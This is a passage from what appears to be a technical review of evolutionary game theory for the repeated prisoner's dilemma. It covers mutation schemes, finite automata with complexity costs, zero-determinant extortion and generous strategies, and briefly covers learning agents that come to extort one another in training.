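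The two schemes used the same payoffs and strategies but gave very different results. With uniform mutation, TFT was by far the most common strategy over a wide range of selection strengths, and AllD led only under very strong selection. With bitwise mutation, that range shrank, AllD overtook TFT at a much lower strength of selection, and cooperation fell. This may be because the codes for AllD and TFT differ in two digits, so TFT can no longer arise from AllD in one step. It has to come through suspicious tit-for-tat (101), which is neutral against AllD, or through a strategy that cooperates once and then always defects (011), which loses to AllD. AllC is still a single mutation away from TFT. AllC's other two neighbours, which defect once or start defecting after the first round, both exploit it, so cooperation can break down without a direct mutation to AllD.

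García and Traulsen found a similar shift in the group game with 24 strategies, in which players may contribute, defect or abstain and may punish others. A scheme that changed one trait at a time favoured players who abstained and punished nobody. They also report that swapping the positions of two strategies in the three-digit scheme makes an odd strategy, which defects once and then always cooperates, the most common under strong selection. The bitwise scheme has a more natural interpretation than this rearranged one, but nobody has shown that it describes how people or animals change their strategies.

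Their analysis of two strategies, A and B, helps explain why mutation should matter so much in this game. When mutations are rare, the long-run ratio of time spent at A to time spent at B is

(μ_BA/μ_AB) × (ρ_A/ρ_B),

where μ_BA is the chance that a B player's offspring mutates to A, μ_AB is the reverse, and ρ_A and ρ_B are the chances that a single mutant of each type takes over from the other. In their model the second factor is approximately exp(βNΔ/2) in a large population, where β is the strength of selection and Δ = π(A, A) + π(A, B) − π(B, A) − π(B, B). For TFT as A and AllD as B at δ = 0.9, Δ is 1.5. With N = 100 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 1,800, so only an extreme bias in mutation could reverse TFT's advantage. Between TFT and AllC, however, Δ is zero and the factor is 1. The mutation rates alone then decide how a population divides its time between the two, at any population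 size and any strength of selection. Indirect invasions begin with neutral steps of exactly this kind.

García and Traulsen varied the mutation scheme and held the strategies fixed, so none of this establishes that mutation matters more than sophistication. A fair comparison would vary both, but they are hard to separate. In a population that always cooperates, a deterministic memory-one strategy uses only one of its four entries once play is under way, so a change to any of the other three is neutral. With a memory of two rounds, changes to 15 of the 16 entries are neutral, and with three rounds, 63 of 64. Longer memory therefore allows more neutral mutations even under the same mutation rule, though each may weaken the response to a defector less.

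More elaborate strategies can also increase or decrease cooperation. Nowak's 2026 simulations, in which selection drives payoffs toward the maximum, suggest an increase. García and Traulsen's 2025 paper discusses a reputation model in which a larger set of strategies reduces cooperation. Players choose among four rules for acting on others' reputations, and a fixed norm determines who earns a good reputation. When each player's norm can also evolve, the number of strategies grows from 4 to 64. Players with different norms can behave alike and earn the same payoff, so the norms drift and cooperation collapses.

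## Finite automata that pay for complexity

In the simulations with automata of unlimited size, populations left their equilibria mostly through mutants that earned exactly the same payoff as everyone else. If elaborate strategies cost more to run than simple ones, many of these ties disappear, however small the cost. Economists usually model this by charging an automaton a fixed cost k for each internal state. With |S| for the number of states in S, the fitness of S against T is

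U(S, T) = π(S, T) − k|S|.

AllC and AllD have one state each, and TFT has two, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Each state reduces a player's payoff by k. Two TFT players always cooperate with each other, so each earns 3 − 2k and never uses the defecting state. AllC earns 3 − k against TFT, so selection favours it in a TFT population, whereas without the deduction it would spread only by chance. Similarly, deleting any state that a strategy never uses against its own copies leaves its moves against them unchanged and raises its payoff by k, so a strategy in equilibrium has no unused states.

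In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) studied two rational players who prefer simpler automata only when payoffs tie. He compared the way unused threats disappear with the way organizations and human abilities decay when nobody exercises them.

Players can keep a threat in their automata if normal play also uses it. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, gives the example of a two-state automaton usually called Tat-for-Tit. It starts by defecting and switches to cooperation only after the opponent has defected too. If the opponent defects later, it returns to the defecting state. Two copies defect once and then cooperate forever, so they use both states. With T = 4 and the other payoffs as before, AllD alternates between 1 and 4 against this automaton and averages 2.5 in a very long game, less than the 3 from cooperation.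 With T = 5, AllD would also average 3 and would need one state fewer. Rubinstein's 1986 model excludes this solution because players can also simplify their automata during the game. They would discard the defecting state after the first round and could then no longer punish defection.

### Three studies, three answers

Three later studies put such automata into evolving populations. In all three, the game never ends and only the long-run average payoff counts. Binmore and Samuelson (*Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, 1991 working paper, published as an article in 1992) found that only efficient outcomes are stable, which here means cooperation in almost every round. Cooper (*Supergames Played by Finite Automata with Finite Costs of Complexity*, 1996) changed only the form of the complexity cost and found that almost any level of cooperation can be stable.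 Volij (*In defense of DEFECT*, 2001) found that only AllD is stable.

The studies differ in how they judge a mutant whose game payoff against the residents equals the residents' own.

| Study | What decides after a tie in game payoff | Can the mutant still tie? | Stable strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binmore and Samuelson | Payoffs against the mutant, then number of states | Yes | Only those that end up always cooperating |
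| Cooper | Number of states, at a small fixed price each, then payoffs against the mutant | Yes | Some at almost every level of cooperation, if the price is low enough |
| Volij | Number of states, then payoffs against the mutant | No | Only AllD |

The order of the tests matters when a cooperative mutant enters a population of AllD. Grim trigger is a two-state strategy that cooperates until its opponent first defects, then defects forever. Against AllD it loses only the first round, which doesn't affect the long-run average, so both strategies earn 1. Two grim players earn 3 each. If a share ε of the population plays grim, grim players earn 1 + 2ε − 2k on average and AllD players earn 1 − k, so grim does better when ε > k/2.

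As Swinkels and Samuelson (2003) put it, the two concepts take the same limits in a different order. Binmore and Samuelson's order effectively treats k as negligible next to ε, so grim can invade, whereas Volij's treats ε as negligible next to k, so grim cannot. Which order is the better approximation depends on population size. At k = 0.01, grim needs at least two players in a population of 100 to have an advantage over AllD, but 51 in a population of 10,000.

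Volij objects that a strategy can pass Binmore and Samuelson's test without being a Nash equilibrium. In his example, a three-state automaton keeps cooperating after one defection but defects forever after a second. A two-state rival defects until its opponent cooperates and then cooperates forever. Against the three-state automaton, the rival earns as much as another copy of that automaton would and has one state fewer, so a player would gain by switching to the rival. The three-state automaton still counts as stable against the rival under the test, because two copies of the rival defect forever when they meet. In partial defence, Swinkels and Samuelson show that strategies passing the modified test are limits of Nash equilibria in nearby games where a small penalty for complexity trades off continuously against payoffs.

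Cooper attributed his result to deducting a positive amount from a player's payoff for each state. Volij attributed it to neutral stability, which allows a mutant to tie with the incumbent. Neutral stability yields Cooper's wide range of outcomes whether each state lowers the payoff by a fixed amount or the number of states only breaks ties, while strict evolutionary stability yields only AllD in both cases. Allowing players to randomize can also restore a wide range of outcomes. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, proved a folk theorem for two-player games in which using memory lowers a player's payoff and players can use mixed automata.

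Volij also modelled a learning process in which AllD takes over without any mutation. Each player samples some of the others and adopts a best reply, choosing at random among equally good ones. The automata have at most n states, and complexity only breaks ties. A best reply to a single automaton never needs more states than that automaton has, and if the best reply has several states, some equally good reply doesn't depend on the opponent's moves. Once all players happen to adopt a reply of this kind, AllD becomes the only best response. No player then has a reason to switch from AllD, so the process ends there with probability one. Adding rare mutations of any kind doesn't change the outcome, whereas in models that don't penalize complexity, the mutation scheme could determine which strategy prevailed.

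### Why cooperation has to start with defection

van Veelen and García (2012), in *In and out of Equilibrium II*, extended Cooper's analysis to games with δ below 1. They set R = b, P = c, T = b + c and S = 0, with b > c, so a player always gains c by defecting.

They proved that a neutrally stable strategy must open with defection. The strategy can punish an opponent only by moving to a state that it also uses in normal play, and its harshest punishment is the state from which the opponent can earn the least. Suppose the strategy opens with cooperation. After a round of mutual cooperation, the rest of the game is worth less than before because one of the good rounds is over. The worst state must therefore come later in normal play, directly after a round of cooperation. A player who defects in that round gains c and loses nothing afterward, since the harshest punishment is to move to the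 state that was coming next anyway. The strategy is therefore not an equilibrium. If the strategy opens with defection, the opening state can be the worst one, so returning to it punishes the opponent.

The length of the opening limits what players can earn. If two copies defect exactly n times before they first cooperate, their average payoff in a neutrally stable equilibrium satisfies

c + bδⁿ(1 − δ)/(1 − δⁿ⁺¹) ≤ π(S, S) ≤ c + δⁿ(b − c).

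The upper bound is the payoff from n mutual defections followed by permanent cooperation. The lower bound is what AllD would earn if every defection against a cooperative move sent the strategy back to its beginning. An equilibrium payoff can't be lower than this, or players would switch to AllD.

For b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, a single opening defection followed by cooperation yields 1, 2, 2, 2 and so on, or 1.90 on average. AllD would average 1.95 against such a strategy by earning 1, 3, 1, 3 and so on, so no equilibrium exists. With two opening defections, AllD earns 1, 1, 3 repeatedly, while the strategy can earn 1, 1 and then 2 in every later round.

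| Opening defections | Lower bound | Upper bound | Possible equilibrium payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 1.90 | None |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.81 | 1.60 to 1.81 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 1.73 | 1.42 to 1.73 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.35 | 1.10 to 1.35 |

These are outer limits, and not every payoff between them belongs to an equilibrium. A three-state automaton reaches 1.81 by defecting twice, cooperating from then on, and starting again if the opponent defects during the cooperative phase. It is neutrally stable when k is below 0.09. Above that value, a two-state automaton that defects once and then always cooperates does better, because having one fewer state saves it more than it loses in round two. When δ is below c/b, which is one half here, AllD is the only equilibrium.

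### Why AllD is the most stable

Complexity costs remove unused states but not unused transitions, which are the rules for moving between states after something that never happens in normal play. Changing such a rule adds no state, so it costs nothing. For example, a mutant of the three-state automaton can defect twice and then cooperate regardless of what its opponent does. Binmore and Samuelson call such look-alikes toothless. The mutant is neutral, but AllD averages 2.62 against it and can invade once toothless players make up about 21% of the population, or less if k is substantial. Every equilibrium with some cooperation has a toothless look-alike, so all of them are vulnerable to indirect invasion.

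AllD has only one state, so no other automaton of the same size plays like it. van Veelen and García proved that it also has a uniform invasion barrier, a single share of the population below which every other strategy loses ground. An automaton with more states that always defects against its own copies gets the same game payoffs as AllD but has a higher complexity cost, so it does worse at any share. An automaton that cooperates with its copies must at some point cooperate with AllD too, since it cannot tell them apart until then. In the example above, cooperating with AllD leaves it worse off than AllD until it makes up at least 11% of the population, and a positive k raises that threshold.

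Schlag (1993), in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, reached a similar result with the replicator equation, but also found that Tat-for-Tit has a weaker form of stability. This stability requires a few exploiters to be present already. They do much worse against Tat-for-Tit than against its look-alike that doesn't punish defection, and they reduce the look-alike's numbers before it becomes common enough to endanger cooperation. When players are very patient and each additional state reduces payoffs very little, AllD and Tat-for-Tit (with its look-alikes) are the only pure strategies that are stable in this weaker sense, under an extra condition on the payoffs. In the same limit, AllD loses its protection against arbitrary mutants, because even a small group of grim players can take over. A population can thus return to cooperation after a disturbance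 even though no cooperative strategy meets the stricter stability condition.

### What happens as the cost approaches zero

In the equilibrium analysis, AllD has an invasion barrier when states have any positive cost k, however small, but none when k = 0. In a finite population, though, the chance that one strategy replaces another changes smoothly with k, so a very small cost should produce nearly the same behaviour as no cost.

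The link between the two is what van Veelen and García call "almost neutral" mutants. Suspicious tit-for-tat behaves like AllD in a population of AllD but has an extra state. Suppose AllD players have fitness 1 in a Moran process and the extra state lowers the mutant's fitness to 1 − k. In a population of 100, the mutant's chance of taking over is 95% of a neutral mutant's at k = 0.001, 58% at k = 0.01, and about 1/3,400 at k = 0.1. When k is small enough, suspicious tit-for-tat can therefore still spread by chance and open the way for more cooperative strategies. On the way out of cooperation, AllC has a strict advantage over TFT at any positive k, but the advantage shrinks with k, so at small k the replacement of TFT again depends mainly on drift.

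A small cost per state slows moves into cooperation and speeds up moves out of it, because routes in typically require extra states and routes out often remove them. Simulations by Van Veelen and García, with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, fit this account. They compared costs of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and zero per state over a range of continuation probabilities. As the cost fell, average cooperation rose towards the cost-free level. In the never-ending game, a cost of 0.1 brought cooperation close to zero.

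Larger populations had less cooperation in simulations with k = 0.01, δ = 0.85 and up to 1,024 players. Selection acts more reliably on small differences when there are more players. In the Moran example, a cost of 0.01 reduces a mutant's chance of fixation to 58% of the neutral chance among 100 players, and to about 1/2,300 of the neutral chance among 1,000. The published version, *In and out of equilibrium II* (2019), concludes that cooperation can settle anywhere between zero and its cost-free level, depending on the cost and the population size.

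Results that hold for any positive cost of complexity may not hold in finite populations. In a group game analysed in *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence in others-only public goods* (2025), for example, any cost of complexity keeps further conditional strategies from invading a stable mixture. If the cost were small enough, those strategies could still enter a finite population by drift.

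Making the penalty for complexity vanishingly small does not lead to full cooperation in the never-ending game, although Binmore and Samuelson's result might suggest it would. When extra states barely reduce payoffs, strategies can again keep punishments they don't use, including those that protect equilibria with only partial cooperation. A mutant's attempt to get more cooperation from such a strategy can trigger permanent defection. In the simulations, average cooperation therefore levelled off below 100%.

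### Is the number of states the right measure?

Rubinstein himself called the measure "fairly naive". Every state reduces a player's payoff in every period, however rarely the automaton uses it, but complicated transitions and the work of finding a good strategy do not. Tat-for-Tit and the similar automaton that never punishes defection therefore count as equally complex, although only Tat-for-Tit has to monitor its opponent once cooperation begins. Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram proposed a measure that includes the effort of monitoring. Under such a measure, the automaton that never punishes is less complex, so it has a selective advantage and cooperation is harder to sustain than when only states count.

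Other measures of complexity favour cooperation. Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, considers a measure that does not count "threat states", in which an automaton punishes forever. Grim trigger is then no more complex than AllC, and AllC is once again a neutral mutant. Chen also proposes that players not simplify a strategy if doing so would tempt the opponent to defect. This rule protects grim even when threat states are counted, but it requires foresight, which a population changing by mutation and selection lacks.

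Computer scientists have often limited the number of states instead of penalizing players for each one, and this can have the opposite effect on cooperation. When the last round is known, a limit can keep players from counting down to it. Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that even a very high limit can make cooperation an equilibrium. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis developed the idea in 1994. According to Yue and Mengrui, in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, their construction makes each player memorize a sequence at the start and later prove that it still remembers the sequence. This uses up the memory the player would need to count towards the end and defect. The arrangement is fragile, because a somewhat larger automaton can both remember the sequence and count. *Time and the Prisoner's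 Dilemma* adds that such patterns collapse when there is noise.

Complexity measures based on general programs can rank strategies quite differently from those based on automata. An automaton that defects a million times before cooperating needs more than a million states, while a program can do the same with a short counting loop. For finitely repeated games, *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines* cites a result that players can sustain cooperation if and only if the shortest program for one player's strategy is much shorter than the number of rounds. It also points out that program length ignores running time and storage, which may be the scarcer resources.

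All these measures assess a strategy for one game at a time. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* notes that complexity costs add up over all the situations an individual faces, so one sophisticated rule that covers many of them can cost less than a separate simple rule for each. If an individual already keeps track of its partners for other reasons, reciprocating might add very little to its complexity costs, and the almost neutral mutants that lead out of full defection would arise more easily.

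## Extortionate strategies in games with one-round memory

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson showed that a player who remembers only the last round can force a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. This holds whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent remembers more. Press and Dyson called such strategies zero-determinant (ZD) strategies, after a step in their proof. Extortionate ZD strategies guarantee their user a multiple of whatever the opponent gains from cooperation.

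### How one player fixes a relation between two payoffs

The game is repeated forever, and a player's payoff is the average per round. Player X uses a stochastic memory-one strategy with cooperation probabilities p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD, where the subscripts give the previous round's moves, X's first. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a proof that doesn't need determinants.

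1. Compare X's probability of cooperating in the next round with what X has just done, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. The change is p_CC − 1 after CC, p_CD − 1 after CD, p_DC after DC and p_DD after DD.
2. Add up the expected changes over many rounds. The total is the difference between X's probability of cooperating at the end and at the start, which is never more than 1 in size. The average change per round therefore approaches zero.
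3. Suppose X has chosen the four probabilities so that the change after each outcome equals αx + βy + γ, where x and y are the payoffs to X and to the opponent Y from that outcome. The average change is then απ_X + βπ_Y + γ, where π_X and π_Y are the long-run average payoffs, and by step 2 it must be zero.

Y's behaviour determines how often each outcome occurs, but the equation holds for any mixture of outcomes, so Y cannot avoid it by using a longer memory or changing strategy between moves.

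X's four probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, which limits what X can enforce. With the payoffs used here, X can fix Y's payoff at any level from 1 to 3 by setting α = 0, which makes X an "equalizer". X cannot fix its own payoff, except with a degenerate strategy that repeats its first move forever.

### Extortion at three to one

An extortionate strategy enforces

π_X − P = χ(π_Y − P), with χ > 1.

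X's surplus over the payoff from mutual defection is then always χ times Y's. X achieves this by making each change in step 3 equal to φ[(x − P) − χ(y − P)], where φ is a positive scaling factor. For χ = 3, any φ up to 1/13 keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1, and Press and Dyson use the midpoint, 1/26.

| Last outcome (X's move first) | x − 1 | y − 1 | Change | X's probability of cooperating |
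|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4φ | 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13φ | 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7φ | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Y's best reply is AllC. Against AllC, X cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds, so Y earns 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91, and X earns 41/11, or about 3.73. Their surpluses are about 0.91 and 2.73, respectively. No reply, however complex, earns Y more, because every possible pair of payoffs lies on a line that starts where both players earn 1, and AllC reaches the other end.

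As χ increases, X's payoff rises towards a limit of 4.33 and Y's best payoff falls towards 1, which leaves Y almost no reason to cooperate. With χ = 1 and φ = 1/5, the same formula gives TFT, which keeps the two payoffs equal.

Similar control is possible in games that end. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, derived the lowest continuation probability at which a player can enforce a given relation. For extortion with the payoffs used here, their formula gives

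δ ≥ (2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1),

which is 9/13 at χ = 3, or an average of 3.25 rounds. As χ falls towards 1 the required δ rises towards 1, so TFT equalizes payoffs only in a game that never ends.

### What the short-memory theorem proves

Press and Dyson also claimed that longer memory gives Y no advantage over a short-memory X. If X remembers one round and Y remembers a thousand, X's next move depends only on the last outcome, so given that outcome, it is statistically independent of how Y uses the older rounds. A memory-one player whose probability of cooperating after each of the four outcomes matched Y's frequency of cooperating after that outcome would produce the same long-run outcomes against X, and hence the same payoffs for both. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge, Press relays the economist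 Drew Fudenberg's explanation that only the players' own memories link one round to the next, so a player has reason to take the past into account only if the opponent does.

The theorem covers one pairing with a fixed X. The four frequencies are averages over the histories that arise against X, and a different opponent would produce different histories. The same thousand-round strategy can therefore match one memory-one strategy when it plays one opponent and a different memory-one strategy when it plays another. In a population, a strategy meets many opponents, including its own copies, and there may be no single memory-one strategy that matches it against all of them.

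For example, suppose Y defects in the first round and cooperates in the second. If the opponent has made the same two moves, Y keeps cooperating until the opponent defects. Otherwise, Y plays the extortionate strategy above for the rest of the game. An opening that identifies copies of a strategy is called a handshake, and in an endless game it does not lower Y's average payoff. Y earns 3 against its copies and extorts everyone else. A memory-one extortioner cannot do this, because the payoff relation it enforces also applies to its copies.

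Adami and Hintze (2012) raise this objection in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*. They also calculate how much recognition helps an equalizer that holds opponents to a payoff of 2. If it cooperates with players who carry its tag, it can drive out AllD when it starts with more than 20% of the population. Against defectors who also recognize and cooperate with one another, it needs more than 69%. Mimics could also copy the equalizer's tag.

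Memory matters even less for controlling payoffs than Press and Dyson showed. Dimou and McAvoy proved that if a strategy with any length of memory can enforce a relation between the payoffs, so can one that uses only the opponent's last move and the probability with which the player last cooperated. Such a strategy is not quite memory-one, because that probability can depend on earlier rounds. The result covers only what a player can enforce, and a strategy that enforces no such relation may still do well in a population.

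### Opponents that adapt and opponents that refuse

Press and Dyson used "evolutionary" to describe a single opponent who adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff without considering that X might change too. In their numerical experiments with χ = 5, Y took small steps that increased its payoff. Every run ended with the maximum for both players, 3.94 for X and 1.59 for Y, although they had no proof that this always happens. In the Edge discussion, the mathematician Karl Sigmund and the biologist Martin Nowak objected that such a player adapts but does not evolve, since evolution requires a population.

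If Y believes X can change its strategy, Y can also refuse to cooperate until X offers better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. At χ = 3, switching from AllC to AllD lowers Y's payoff by 0.91 per round and X's by 2.73. Refusing benefits Y only if X eventually lowers χ.

Experiments with people have produced conflicting results. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortionate co-players outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous ones, because people did not fully cooperate with them. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned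 more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs earned more than the payoff from mutual cooperation. People may see less point in resisting a program that will not change its strategy, but they may also care less about fairness towards a machine.

### Why extortion fails in large populations

A strategy that becomes common mostly meets copies of itself. When two extortioners with the same χ meet, each enforces π − P = χ(π − P), which holds only if both earn P. The table shows payoffs for the χ = 3 strategy in an endless game without errors.

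| Opponent | Extortioner earns | Opponent earns | Two copies of the opponent earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AllD | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TFT | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 | 3 |
| AllC | 3.73 | 1.91 | 3 |

The extortioner never scores less than its opponent, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, because win-stay, lose-shift earns 1.45 against extortioners, while they earn 1 against each other. Win-stay, lose-shift also resists extortioners once it is common, since they earn 2.36 against it and it earns 3 against itself. AllC can also invade extortioners but cannot replace them. Under the replicator equation, the two settle at 4/9 extortioners and 5/9 AllC, with an average payoff of 2.52. AllD can invade this mixture, where it earns 3.22.

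In very small populations, beating one's opponent matters almost as much as earning a high payoff, so extortioners can outperform win-stay, lose-shift. A lone win-stay, lose-shift player among N − 1 extortioners has a surplus of 0.45. Each extortioner meets that player in only one of its N − 1 pairings, so its average surplus is 1.36/(N − 1). The extortioners therefore have the higher surplus when N is below 4 (in general, below 1 + χ).

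Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund tested extortion in finite populations playing the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up a payoff c to give the other player a benefit b. Players copied more successful players and occasionally switched strategy at random. With an extortioner, TFT, AllD, AllC and win-stay, lose-shift available, extortioners were never the most common, but they helped cooperation. Populations with only AllD and win-stay, lose-shift could stay stuck in defection for a long time. Extortioners are neutral mutants of AllD, so they can replace it by drift, and win-stay, lose-shift can then replace them.

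The same study also let mutants use any memory-one strategy, and compared how much time the population spent close to extortionate strategies with the time expected if payoffs made no difference. Selection favoured extortion only in very small populations (up to about ten players with the study's parameters). In larger populations, strategies resembling win-stay, lose-shift took over and average payoffs rose.

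Extortion did succeed when the two players came from separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes living inside them, because extortioners then never meet each other. Extortioners also have to evolve more slowly than their partners. Once the partners always cooperate, an extortioner would earn even more by playing AllD, so hosts that adapted quickly would switch to AllD and lose the microbes' cooperation. In one simulation with fast-evolving microbes, the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus.

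Adami and Hintze found that equalizers fail for much the same reason. Their example cooperates with probabilities 0.99, 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 after CC, CD, DC and DD, which fixes every opponent's average payoff at 2 per round. It outscores win-stay, lose-shift by 2.45 to 2, but two copies of it earn only 2 each, while two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 each. Under the replicator equation, it dies out whatever its starting share of the population. Simulations with 1,024 players, in which pairs played about 500 rounds on average, gave much the same result.

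Further simulations added mutation and started the whole population with this equalizer. The population evolved into a forgiving cooperator that cooperates after mutual defection 42% of the time, even though the equalizer beats this cooperator when they are the only two strategies. The equalizer earns 2.125 against the cooperator, while the cooperator earns 2.11 against its own copies. But the equalizer is a ZD strategy, and ZD strategies require an exact algebraic relation between their probabilities, as *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* also notes. Almost any mutation breaks this relation, and the resulting mutants then compete with the equalizer.

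### Generous strategies and what "robust" means

Dyson drew attention in the Edge discussion to a tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin in which an extortionate strategy won many matches with a low total score. A generous ZD strategy had a high score but won few matches. A generous strategy measures payoffs down from R instead of up from P. It enforces

R − π_X = g(R − π_Y), with g > 1,

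so whenever cooperation is incomplete, the generous player falls further short of R than its opponent does. With g = 1.5 and the payoffs used here, one such strategy cooperates with probabilities 1, 0.4, 0.65 and 0.1 after CC, CD, DC and DD. Against AllD it earns 0.86, while AllD earns 1.57. It loses the match, but its copies earn 3 from one another and AllD players earn only 1.

In *From extortion to generosity*, Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy evolutionary robust if no single mutant has a better chance than a neutral one, 1/N, of taking over a population of N. They proved that, under weak selection, a generous ZD strategy is robust against mutants with any length of memory when

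g ≤ (2N − 1)/(N + 1).

The bound is 1.97 for N = 100 and approaches 2 in large populations. Suppose a mutant falls short of R by m when it plays a resident, and the resident falls short by gm in the same match. Residents earn R from one another, and since 2R > T + S, no mutant can earn more than R from its copies. Even a mutant that earns R from its copies is favoured only if (N + 1)gm exceeds (2N − 1)m. Memory affects only the mutant's payoff against its copies in this calculation, and that payoff is already at its maximum. The result avoids the gap in the short-memory theorem because it accounts for how mutants do against one another.

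A strategy can therefore be too generous to be robust. Win-stay, lose-shift is not robust either, and Stewart and Plotkin identified a strategy that selection favours to replace it. They also simulated populations in which mutants could be any memory-one strategy, with b = 3 and c = 1. Across ten million takeovers, all but the smallest populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous ZD strategies as expected by chance.

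The studies allow quite different challengers.

| Result | Strategies allowed as challengers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A ZD strategy enforces its payoff relation (Press and Dyson) | Any strategy, with any memory | One pair, endless game |
| Win-stay, lose-shift drives out equalizers (Adami and Hintze) | Only the two strategies | Large population, no mutation |
| Selection does not favour extortion (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund) | Five strategies, then all memory-one strategies | More than about ten players |
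| Generous ZD strategies are robust (Stewart and Plotkin) | Any strategy, with any memory | Weak selection, one mutant type at a time |
| Populations spend most extra time near generous ZD strategies (Stewart and Plotkin) | All memory-one strategies, drawn uniformly | Rare mutations, all but the smallest populations |

A robust strategy can still be invaded indirectly. AllC is a neutral mutant of a generous ZD strategy, as it is of TFT, so it can spread by drift and then allow AllD to invade. The simulations include this route, but they do not include mutants that remember two or more rounds, or test generous strategies against opponents as varied as the 164 strategies in a later tournament.

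### When the payoffs evolve as well

All these results assume that payoffs stay fixed while strategies evolve. In *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, Stewart and Plotkin (2014) let mutations change payoffs too. If larger benefits from cooperation come with larger costs, cooperation can collapse, and the payoffs may eventually no longer define a prisoner's dilemma. The average payoff can fall even while the payoff for mutual cooperation rises.

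In the donation game, the payoff from mutual cooperation can rise while cooperation becomes harder to sustain. One example involves a strategy that always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability q. An opponent who cooperates gives up c now and raises its chance of receiving b in the next round by 1 − q, so cooperating is worthwhile only if q < 1 − c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and the strategy can forgive up to two thirds of defections. If b rises to 5 and c to 2.8, mutual cooperation gives each player 2.2, but the limit on forgiveness falls to 44%. Fewer strategies then sustain cooperation, and random mutation is less likely to produce one. The proof that generous strategies are robust does not apply here, because it assumes that mutants and residents play for the same payoffs.

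### Extortion by and against learning agents

Press and Dyson's self-interested opponent closely resembles an artificial agent trained to maximize its own reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes how, under extortion, an agent that adapts to increase its return ends up at a point the extortioner has chosen, even though the extortioner's policy has only four parameters. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) likewise attributes the cooperation that zero-determinant strategies produce to the opponent's learning rather than its rationality.

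Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when both sides learn in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents were neural networks that read the whole history of a 100-round game. The networks could adjust to an opponent during a game, while training changed their parameters between games. Agents trained against random memory-one strategies learned to identify each opponent and play a best reply within the game. The researchers then froze the parameters of one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, pushing it into unequal cooperation and taking the larger share of the reward. When two of these extortionate agents trained against each other, both became more cooperative.

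Two zero-determinant (ZD) extortioners would have held each other to the payoff from mutual defection. These agents, however, still adapted to their opponents, so each could change the other's behaviour by applying pressure. "Extortion" also has a looser meaning here, because nothing fixed the ratio between the payoffs.

Agents could also reach cooperation without the separate stages if they played half their games against other learners and half against random memory-one strategies. This worked with both a standard learning algorithm and a new one designed for the study. But agents that trained only against other learners ended in mutual defection, as did agents given information identifying their opponent at the start of each game. Neither group had a reason to learn to infer an opponent's strategy during play, the ability that makes an agent open to extortion.

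## Two-round memory, large populations and frequent mutation

Larger strategy sets can also produce more cooperation, most clearly in Nowak's 2026 simulations. In populations of 1,000 with frequent mutation, players who remembered two rounds reached the highest possible average payoff in every game he tested. This result depends on population size, the mutation rate and the kinds of mutants that appear, as well as on memory, and two earlier studies help to separate these effects.

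### What randomizing and memory add when mutations are rare

Baek and colleagues studied the donation game, in which a cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains b. When players could use only deterministic reactive strategies, populations mostly cycled from AllD to TFT to AllC and back to AllD. They spent most of their time at AllD because it is the hardest to leave. TFT gains an advantage there only once there are two TFT players, who can cooperate with each other. By contrast, a single AllC player does better than the TFT players around it, because it does not prolong retaliation after a mistake, and a single AllD player does better than the AllC players around it.

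Allowing players to randomize adds generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), which always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability q. GTFT recovers from mistakes and resists AllD if q is low enough. Stochastic reactive strategies therefore sustained more cooperation than deterministic ones when cooperating reduced a player's own payoff only a little. When it reduced that payoff a lot, they sustained slightly less, because mutation took longer to produce TFT, the strategy that breaks up AllD populations.

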